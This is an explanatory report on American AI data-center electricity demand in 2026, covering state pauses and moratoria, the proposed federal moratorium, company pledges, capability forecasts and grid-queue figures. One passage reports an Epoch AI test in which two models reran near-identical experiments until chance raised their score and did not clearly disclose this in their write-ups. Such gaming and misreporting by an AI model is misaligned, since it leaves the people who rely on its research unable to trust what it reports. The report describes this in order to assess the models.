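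Small developers had more to lose than larger companies, which could wait. A lawyer told Webb that one client had asked whether it could drop out and recover its fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt site. Several operators, including Skybox and Mara, publicly committed to Abbott's standards within a week (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). If the audit removes projects with no land, customer or financing, the remaining companies will have less competition for power.

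Hinojosa called for a full moratorium until the legislature met, and Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen called the order "another Band-Aid". *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted the order would do much to curb growth. The schedule also suited Abbott, who was in a close race, because ERCOT said it would approve no large data centers until after the November election, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

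### New York's moratorium

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, creating the first statewide data-center moratorium in force in the country. The order directs the state's environmental agency to pause review of incomplete permit applications to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Projects that already have permits are exempt, according to Fortune (2026). The order's wording also seems to exempt applications the agency had already accepted as complete.

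During the pause, another state agency is writing a general environmental impact statement on data centers. In 2025, Anthropic asked the federal government for a similar general review to speed up reviews of individual projects, but in New York, projects have to wait until the general review is finished.

The moratorium will end when the new standards are final or after one year, whichever comes first, according to Quartz (2026), so it could last until July 2027. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, but the order affects only those that are large enough and still need state environmental permits. It may affect a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County. A member of Hochul's staff expected the order to affect any project that still needed discretionary permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium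 executive order* (2026).

The legislature had wanted to go further. The bill it passed on June 4 would impose a one-year halt on permits for data centers with peak loads above 20 megawatts, create separate electricity and water rates for data centers, and add labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Senate passed it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul had not signed the bill when she issued her order, and her office called it complicated.

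Other governments took narrower steps or stopped short. One was Loudoun County, in the northern Virginia cluster, whose vote is among the headlines in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | April | Statewide moratorium bill | Governor Janet Mills vetoed it |
| New York legislature | June | One-year pause on permits for sites over 20 MW | Both houses passed it, still unsigned in mid-July |
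| Arizona | June | Three-year halt to new sales tax breaks for data centers | Governor Katie Hobbs signed it |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | September | Pause on new data center applications | County board voted for it |

Arizona's law stops the state from offering new tax breaks for data centers but still allows companies to build them. Hochul also wanted to repeal New York's exemption. Such breaks can become expensive. The Texas sales tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and is projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029. While some states were moving to limit their tax breaks, the industry was seeking more federal support. OpenAI had asked Washington the previous autumn for a 35 percent tax credit for AI data centers.

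### What the companies promised to pay

The companies had tried to address complaints about electricity bills before most of these measures. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Sacks described it in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) as a pledge that new data centers would not raise residential electricity prices.

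The companies commit to build, bring or buy enough new power to meet their data centers' needs and to pay for grid upgrades, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. The trade publication TechInformed reports that they will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, and work with grid operators to make backup generators available in emergencies.

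The pledge is voluntary. A company takes on a legal obligation only when it signs a contract with a utility or when a state commission writes the terms into utility rates. It is also unclear how the pledge applies to data centers that a signatory rents. For example, OpenAI signed it, but SB Energy, the developer of OpenAI's planned Ohio campus, did not.

Household bills could still rise even if every company honors its pledge. A company that pays for its own gas plants still competes with utilities for turbines and fuel, which raises the price of both. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the commitment as covering power supply and grid works. Companies can pay those costs directly, but Sacks's broader promise about prices depends on the whole electricity market.

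Abbott's June order required Texas regulators to charge data centers for their grid infrastructure whether or not the companies behind them had signed the pledge.

### The forecasts as a case for stopping

On March 25, three weeks after the White House ceremony, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers. Their reasons included electricity bills, the environment and the industry's own forecasts. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

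The opening of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* consists largely of executives' statements. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the AI revolution would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution. The bill does not mention AGI, but the automation Suleyman forecast is close to OpenAI's definition of it.

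The bill also quotes executives on the dangers of AI. Amodei thought it "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. Altman wrote in 2023 that leading developers would need to coordinate to build superintelligence safely.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez thus accept the premise of the companies' argument for more power, that very capable AI is close, but draw the opposite conclusion. If AI is about to replace much of the workforce, and its developers say it may be dangerous, Congress has little time to prepare. It has passed no law that addresses either problem, and more data centers would bring both closer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to link AI to data centers, its most visible form in many communities.

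The bill would stop work on new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites over 20 megawatts with the dense computer racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that:

- Require federal approval of AI products before their release.
- Prevent job displacement and share the wealth from AI with the public.
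- Ensure that new data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment.
- Let affected communities reject a data center.
- Ban subsidies for the sites and require union jobs with strong labor standards.

Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it. Read literally, some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet, because almost any large building does some harm to the environment, so a temporary pause could become permanent without a vote.

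### Would a pause hand the lead to others?

The usual objection to a pause is that data centers would go abroad and other countries would take the lead. The companies had used this argument since 2024, when OpenAI warned that investment lost by the United States would go to Chinese projects. Some executives quoted in the bill supported a slowdown only if others joined. Hassabis said he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. The bill includes their conditions but would have the United States stop first.

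Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez address this in their bill, which would ban exports of American chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it difficult for an American developer to move a planned campus to the Persian Gulf, because the campus would need American chips. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, and on computers already installed overseas. It would also cut off allies until they had similar laws.

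How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how long the pause lasts. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Congress could easily take longer than that to pass the required laws. The lead would not disappear as soon as construction stopped, because American developers could still train models in existing data centers and improve their methods, but China would keep adding computers during the pause.

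If AGI is very close, blocking new data centers would also come too late. A large data center takes about two years to build, so canceling one that has not broken ground would not stop a company from training a model next year. The moratorium's ban on upgrades and unfinished sites would matter more. A construction moratorium would affect AI progress most if dangerous systems were several years away, but Congress would then have more time to pass laws without a moratorium in place.

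Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can therefore disagree about whether to build, because one worries more about losing control of the technology and the other about China getting it first. They might also disagree about whether China would agree to slow down.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It warned that AI products could threaten "long-term economic and social stability", whereas the March announcement had referred to "the future of humanity". The Associated Press's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

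### AI companies propose to slow down

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, also asked the government to help create tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. He published a second essay on November 30, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

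In it, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge volumes of data. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

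Amodei also proposed five elements for a federal law, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agreed but objected that Anthropic was still racing to build superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

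On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the steps by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

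Both companies proposed limiting models, whereas Sanders wanted to limit data-center construction. Limits on models would still allow new data centers to run existing AI for hospitals or banks, which the moratorium would block. But a construction site is much easier to inspect than a model, and a company might make its model more capable without raising its score on the agreed test.

### Did they ask for less power?

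Neither company appears to have reduced its requests for electricity. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In June, Brockman had said that the world would not have enough computing to meet customer demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. By his estimate, only 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion who used ChatGPT.

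Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to affect a power plant. If the power for the largest training run grows 2.27-fold a year, as in EPRI's example, it grows by about 10 percent in six weeks. If every later training run also started six weeks late, the largest run at any given date would need about 9 percent less power. The chips would also stay in use during the delay.

OpenAI's proposal could eventually matter more. If companies agreed to stop advancing their models at some level of ability for several years, they would have less reason to build ever larger training sites, which would weaken the case for rushing a five-gigawatt site through its permits. But total electricity demand might keep rising. OpenAI would still have its 20-year lease on eight gigawatts in Ohio and could use that capacity for inference.

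It also makes the companies' position harder to explain to a utility commission. In March 2025 Anthropic warned that a power shortage could force developers to postpone their work. Twenty months later it postponed a training run for safety reasons. A company can reasonably want to set its own pace rather than be held back by a shortage, but a regulator may ask why the public should hurry to build for a company that is delaying its own work.

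### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. Both candidates for governor of Texas had campaigned on data centers. Webb reports that Abbott's campaign said he would make them "pay their own way", and that Hinojosa accused him of making Texas "the wild west of data centers". Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. Abbott, a Republican, had imposed the Texas pause, while Maine's Democratic governor had vetoed a moratorium there.

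Data centers were one of many issues in the campaign, so the national result is weak evidence of what voters think about them. Local elections may matter more for individual projects, since a county board with a new majority can block one regardless of who runs Congress. In August, Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, wondered whether state politicians really opposed data centers or, in what he called the cynical view, were slowing construction a little to get reelected. He expected no clear answer until after the election.

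The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill will expire before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Any new law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats who want to slow data centers will also face the permitting law that the outgoing Congress passed and Trump signed on December 3, which speeds up permits and power lines for data centers.

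## The forecasts and power targets against the record

Anthropic forecast powerful AI for late 2026 at the earliest, and Trump signed the permitting law on December 3, 2026. In its March 2025 letter, the company set two power targets for 2027, five gigawatts for a single training run and 50 more for the whole AI industry. Developers have since asked utilities to connect several times those amounts. The AI forecast, the power targets and the developers' requests are separate claims, and they have fared differently.

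### Powerful AI, property by property

The first of the four properties in Anthropic's definition is intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI now meets Anthropic's standard on any reasonable reading. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but in November 2026 AI systems did work that would win a person the nearest equivalent. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On November 24, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of several other major results. Maier (*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026) reports that one established that the minimum number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices is about n^2.25. Many researchers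 had expected the exponent to be 2. Huiberts (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026) describes two more of the results as solutions to the big open problems in optimization.

The implications for other fields are less clear. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems and reward each success. Biologists and engineers often have to wait for an experiment or a prototype to test their ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has begun testing work that is harder to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.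 But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

In a test closer to a whole research project, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a model (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had described in a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither model's write-up clearly disclosed this, so anyone using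 them for research would have to check everything they reported.

The test covered only one human discovery, and both companies have since released stronger models. But two of these, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper and still did not fully match its results. This suggests that carrying out an idea is part of the difficulty, along with having one.

A month later, METR published evidence that points the other way. It studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the abilities of the company's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports these figures and adds that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic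 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both findings can be true, because an assistant that fails when left alone with a research project can still make a team of good researchers much faster.

The second property is the ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Companies have offered models that operate a mouse, keyboard and web browser since 2024, but "every interface" is a demanding standard, and a model could fail it on one obscure accounting program. Tests of ordinary office work give some indirect evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard it sets for employees.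 A model can fail such a task through poor judgment as easily as through trouble operating software, so the result does not settle whether models can use every interface.

### From minutes to weeks

The third property is working alone on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks". METR measures something close to this with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Anthropic wrote its letter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass two 40-hour weeks in the spring of 2027.

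The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, to allow for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the newest figure, 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. This matters less for planning than it seems to, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months at the current rate.

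The kind of task matters much more. METR itself explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Naam puts the time horizon for this internal use, at an 80 percent success rate, at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models and success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

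The 12-minute and 27-hour figures are not directly comparable, because an 80 percent success rate is a stricter standard than 50 percent. Naam's benchmark estimates are extrapolations from a general index of AI ability, and employees may assign some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam addresses. Even so, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. An employer looking for the "highly capable employee" in Anthropic's definition would care more about performance on the real tasks.

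The fourth property is control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools "through digital connections". Software already runs much of this equipment, and a model that can write code can send it commands. If sending commands is enough, models had this property before Anthropic wrote the definition. The definition might instead require a model to run an experiment from start to finish and recover from problems in the lab. The METR and Epoch AI tests don't measure that ability, because they consist of computer work.

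| Property | Position in December 2026 | What remains a matter of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines | Partly met: mathematics and theoretical computer science | How many fields make "most", and whether a model has to do the research alone |
| Use of every digital interface | Partly met | How literally to take "every" |
| Independent work for hours, days or weeks | Met for hours and partly for days on checkable tasks, unmet for weeks | The success rate required, and whether tasks must be as messy as real work |
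| Control of physical equipment | Met on a weak reading, not demonstrated on a strong one | Whether sending commands is enough |

Powerful AI as Anthropic defined it therefore does not exist yet, but none of the company's three dated statements has been proven wrong. The first to come due is the expectation of late 2026 or early 2027. For it to be met, models now have to become much more reliable at ordinary work within months.

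The forecast looks much better than it did in August 2025, when Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Fifteen months later, models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Krishnan and other skeptics can still point to the models' uneven performance. A system that settles a famous conjecture and then misreports a failed experiment is not much like most Nobel Prize winners.

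### Gigawatts running, under construction and announced

The government does not have its own count of the power AI data centers use. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more to replace the current estimates. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), about 1,400 respondents would have to file, and the public can comment until January 26, 2027. Biden and Trump both set their AI power policies without these figures.

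The best substitute is Epoch AI's tracking of the largest sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reproduces the data as of November 18. The table combines some of these figures with figures for projects that have no computers running yet.

| Site | Stage | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Operating and expanding | 1.04 GW | 2.3 GW by March 2028 |
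| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | Operating and expanding | 0.95 GW | 2.1 GW by February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Operating | 0.82 GW | 1.15 GW by November 2026 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Operating and expanding | 0.37 GW | 2.7 GW by May 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Under construction | None | Over 1 GW |
| Portsmouth, Ohio (SB Energy, largely for OpenAI) | Announced | None | 10 GW by 2032 |
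| Stratos, Utah | Announced, delayed by opposition and lawsuits | None | 1.5 GW at first, up to 9 GW |
| Colossus 3, Arizona (SpaceX) | Proposed | None | Up to 6 GW |

The last three projects total 25 gigawatts, about eight times what the four operating sites now use. The Arizona project is the least certain. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, expects $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote.

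The column for running power may count only the power used by equipment, while the column for planned power may count the whole facility's. Planned power is 1.4 times running power at Abilene and two Malaysian sites on the map, and 1.2 times at a Google site in Oklahoma. Epoch AI uses the same multipliers to convert equipment power to facility power, so Abilene may already be complete. Applying them to New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would put the largest site at 1.2 or 1.3 gigawatts instead of one.

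The largest AI site in the world has about a fifth to a quarter of the five gigawatts that Anthropic projected in March 2025 for training a single model in 2027. Five gigawatts is nearly as much as the nine largest sites now use together, and those sites serve several competing companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Musk would each have to more than double the power at their largest sites to reach half that amount.

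The July version of the forecast, two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, has done better. Colossus 2 should pass two gigawatts in February 2027 if it stays on schedule. To match the forecast, a developer would still have to devote the whole site to one training run, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The largest planned total above for an operating site is 2.7 gigawatts, well short of the five forecast for 2028.

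Better chips explain part of the gap between power and ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have computing capacity equal to 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. At the Grok 3 site's ratio of power to chips, that capacity would need more than seven gigawatts, but the New Mexico site will need far less. A forecast of computing capacity could therefore come true in 2028 even if the matching forecast of electricity use does not.

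### The 50 gigawatts and Stargate's ten

The national total is harder to estimate because Epoch AI tracks only some of the sites. In July 2026, the tracked sites held the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27 percent of the world's AI computing, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026). That implies a world total of about 44 million. Colossus 2 has about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle about 790, based on chip counts in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. If all the world's AI chips fall within that range, they draw 38 to 56 gigawatts.

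If half of this is in the United States, as Anthropic assumed in July 2025, American AI had 19 to 28 gigawatts in the middle of 2026. If two thirds is, it had 25 to 38 gigawatts. These figures could be somewhat low because older chips need more power for the same computing, but the country has probably not reached 50 gigawatts.

Anthropic originally asked for 50 *additional* gigawatts by 2027, which would bring the total to 55 when added to EPRI's figure of five gigawatts for 2025. If the lower assumption about the American share is right, capacity would have to double or triple in the 18 months to the end of 2027 to reach that total. The July target of at least 50 gigawatts in total by 2028 is within reach because it would require growth of about 26 to 47 percent a year.

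OpenAI's Stargate is the furthest from its target, which is ten gigawatts by January 2029. Abilene, the largest Stargate site in operation, supplies roughly a tenth of that. The next large sites, in New Mexico and Shackelford, Texas, will cost about $60 billion each, according to Kiplinger. Epoch AI projects the New Mexico site for the last quarter of 2028. Only 0.8 gigawatts of the Portsmouth campus is due by the January 2029 deadline.

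Anthropic is reaching five gigawatts in a different sense from the one in its letter. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, puts the company's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, rising to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. These totals cover many sites and include capacity that Anthropic's partners have yet to switch on. Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-center leases to reach them. Its reason for hurrying also differs from the one in the letter. Each month's head start is worth about $1.3 billion, because customers will pay to use the computers as soon as they are running. This demand is for inference and would exist even if Anthropic never trained a more powerful model.

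### Why 474 gigawatts of requests do not mean 474 gigawatts of demand

When Abbott paused connections, Texas had 474 gigawatts of large-customer requests in its queue, more than five times the state's record peak demand. That was also more than four times the roughly 106 gigawatts of connections that Berkeley Lab's 2026 forecast implies for all American data centers in 2028.

Much of the difference comes from duplicate filings. A developer with a customer for one 500-megawatt data center does not know which utility can connect it first, so it may apply to four. Together, the utilities then count two gigawatts. If the developer builds one site and uses half of its connection on average, it draws 250 megawatts, an eighth of the utilities' total. This overcount can occur even when the developer and the utilities all act honestly.

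Other requests are speculative. Someone with an option on land near a large power line can apply without a tenant, hoping to sell the site at a higher price once it has a place in the queue. The expected wait encourages more of these requests, because a developer who might need power in 2031 has to apply now. Many requests also cover sites that would grow over five years or more, so even genuine projects will not need all their power at once.

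About 200 of the 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue are in ERCOT's first group study. The 17 projects that had passed every study and were waiting to switch on came to 6.6 gigawatts, or 1.4 percent of the queue. Because the queue is young, that percentage understates how much developers will eventually build. Power plants have gone through queues for decades, so their completion rate may be a better guide. If Texas data centers matched the 13 percent rate for plants requested between 2000 and 2020, about 62 of the 474 gigawatts would be built, still a large increase for a grid that has never served 100 gigawatts.

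Plans for private power plants warrant the same skepticism. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve data centers directly, and another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants planned for the grid, in large part because of data centers. The gas plants serving data centers directly would alone take 14 years to build at the fastest sustained pace of American gas construction in the last 15 years.

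A purchase is better evidence of demand for power than a plan. In November, Anthropic took over orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators in a $3.4 billion deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). At $2 billion per gigawatt, a company does not order generators in four places if it expects to use only one set. Sites with their own generators may also never appear in a utility's queue, so a regulator who simply discounts the queue could miss some real demand.

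### How the demand forecasts have changed

Analysts who start from chips or energy use have revised their forecasts much less than the queues have grown. Berkeley Lab's 2026 update barely changed its electricity estimate for 2028. The biggest revision was to existing capacity. Epoch AI counted three times as much AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025 as EPRI had assumed for that year. An error that large about existing data centers is a reason not to be very confident in forecasts for 2030. The government now wants to count these data centers, which may help.

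Grid operators have a harder job than the analysts because they have to commit money. PJM buys generating capacity in advance to cover its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. Its auction for 2028–2029, held in July 2026, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability, according to PJM figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI. PJM measures that shortfall against its own forecast, so it doesn't prove AI's demand. If some of the data centers in the forecast never open, the shortage will shrink or disappear, but customers will already have paid the higher prices it caused. If they all open, PJM may have to cut power to some customers. PJM can't wait to see how many open, because power plants take years to build.

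### Three trillion dollars and a falling market

Spending commitments are firmer than connection requests. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion as of late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). At OpenAI's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 60 gigawatts. The actual capacity will probably be lower, because the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Many of the buildings will also be abroad.

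Investors became less confident in this spending in the fall. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction.

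Share prices fell in the same weeks as the mathematical proofs came out, so investors were evidently not lowering their estimates of AI's abilities. A model can prove the Riemann hypothesis without earning enough to repay the loan on a $50 billion site. Part of the fall also reflected investors' views on politics, so share prices are a poor guide to demand for electricity.

Lower prices make new leases harder to finance, though they do not cancel signed ones. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on outside money. If the decline lasts, it should affect electricity demand first through projects due in 2028 and later, which have not yet bought their chips.

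### Right about the models, too high on the power

So far, the record suggests that Anthropic's capability forecast was roughly right and its power forecast was too high. The November proofs came within the period Anthropic had given for powerful AI, and the largest site in the world then had about one gigawatt. A developer could have spread a training run across several sites, but a five-gigawatt run would have needed nearly as much power as the nine largest sites combined. Developers got this far with much less power in one place than Anthropic had told the government to expect, though the remaining steps to powerful AI may require more.

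EPRI had projected a much smaller training run from the historical trend, without assuming any shortage of power, and its projection was closer to what happened. More power might still have brought the same results sooner, and Anthropic's executives had good commercial reasons to complain of shortages.

Inference is growing quickly enough that American AI may well reach 50 gigawatts in 2028, whether or not models ever work reliably for weeks at a time. In that case the power target would have been right, but not for the reason that made it urgent, and much of the load would come from customers using ordinary chatbots and coding tools.

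Officials therefore need different evidence to judge how fast AI is advancing and whether a particular data center will need power. METR's time horizon can help Congress estimate how soon to expect systems that need new safety rules, but Ohio's regulators cannot use it to judge whether a substation will have a customer in 2029. For that they need signed leases, deposits on equipment and a developer who will pay even if the site stays empty. Similarly, a senator who saw half the Texas queue disappear in an audit would be wrong to conclude that AI was slowing down, because the drop would be evidence of land speculation rather than of any change in the models.

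## Which policies would still make sense if AGI came late

Utilities and governments have to commit to power lines years before anyone knows whether the AI forecasts were right. A policy is a safer choice if it would turn out reasonably well under several different futures. Two things are uncertain, when AGI arrives and how much electricity AI uses, and together they give four cases:

- AGI soon, with heavy power use. Developers build AGI by about 2030, and training and running it takes many sites of several gigawatts each. Anthropic described this future in its March 2025 letter.
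- AGI soon, with modest power use. Developers build AGI by about 2030 on sites not much larger than today's, and better chips and methods hold down the total.
- AGI late, with strong demand. AGI is decades away, but people and companies keep paying for more chatbots, coding tools and agents. One forecast of this growth, which Singerman (2026), in *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans*, attributes to 451 Research, has data centers' power supply nearly tripling between 2025 and 2030.
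- AGI late, with weak demand. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes two ways this could happen: AI companies' business models fail to turn a profit, or better hardware and software reduce the power they need.

For most of these decisions, the demand for power matters more than the date of AGI. If demand is high, a utility is in much the same position whenever AGI arrives, because data centers use its substations and pay their bills. If AI turns out to need little power, the substations stand idle, whether AI became very efficient or nobody wanted to buy it.

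However, the reason for low demand would affect who could pay. A company that had built AGI cheaply could probably afford a substation it no longer needed. In a slump, many AI companies might fail at once, just as utilities tried to collect from them. Even if AGI used little power at first, its power use might grow, because cheap AGI would attract many users.

### When the date matters on its own

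If AGI arrives in 2028, a power plant that opens in 2031 is too late to influence who builds it, so a developer or government that expects AGI by then has a reason to pay extra for equipment that can be installed quickly. A three-year delay mostly costs money if AGI arrives in 2045. But an early date weakens the case for slow measures. A transmission line that takes ten years to build cannot help anyone reach AGI in 2028, so people who expect it then have less reason to want the line than people who expect it in 2040.

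The case for using emergency powers also depends on when AGI arrives. Congress designed these powers for short crises, and they lapse within a year at most unless officials renew them. If electricity demand grows steadily for 15 years, Congress and the state commissions have time to hold hearings and decide who pays. A president would have a better case for bypassing Congress and the commissions if AGI were two years away and the country needed the electricity to build it.

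The case for waiving environmental reviews also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, a full review that takes the 2024 median of 2.2 years would finish too late. If AGI is 15 years away, the review takes about a seventh of that time, and the agency may find a less harmful site. A developer who fills a wetland without a review cannot easily restore it if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

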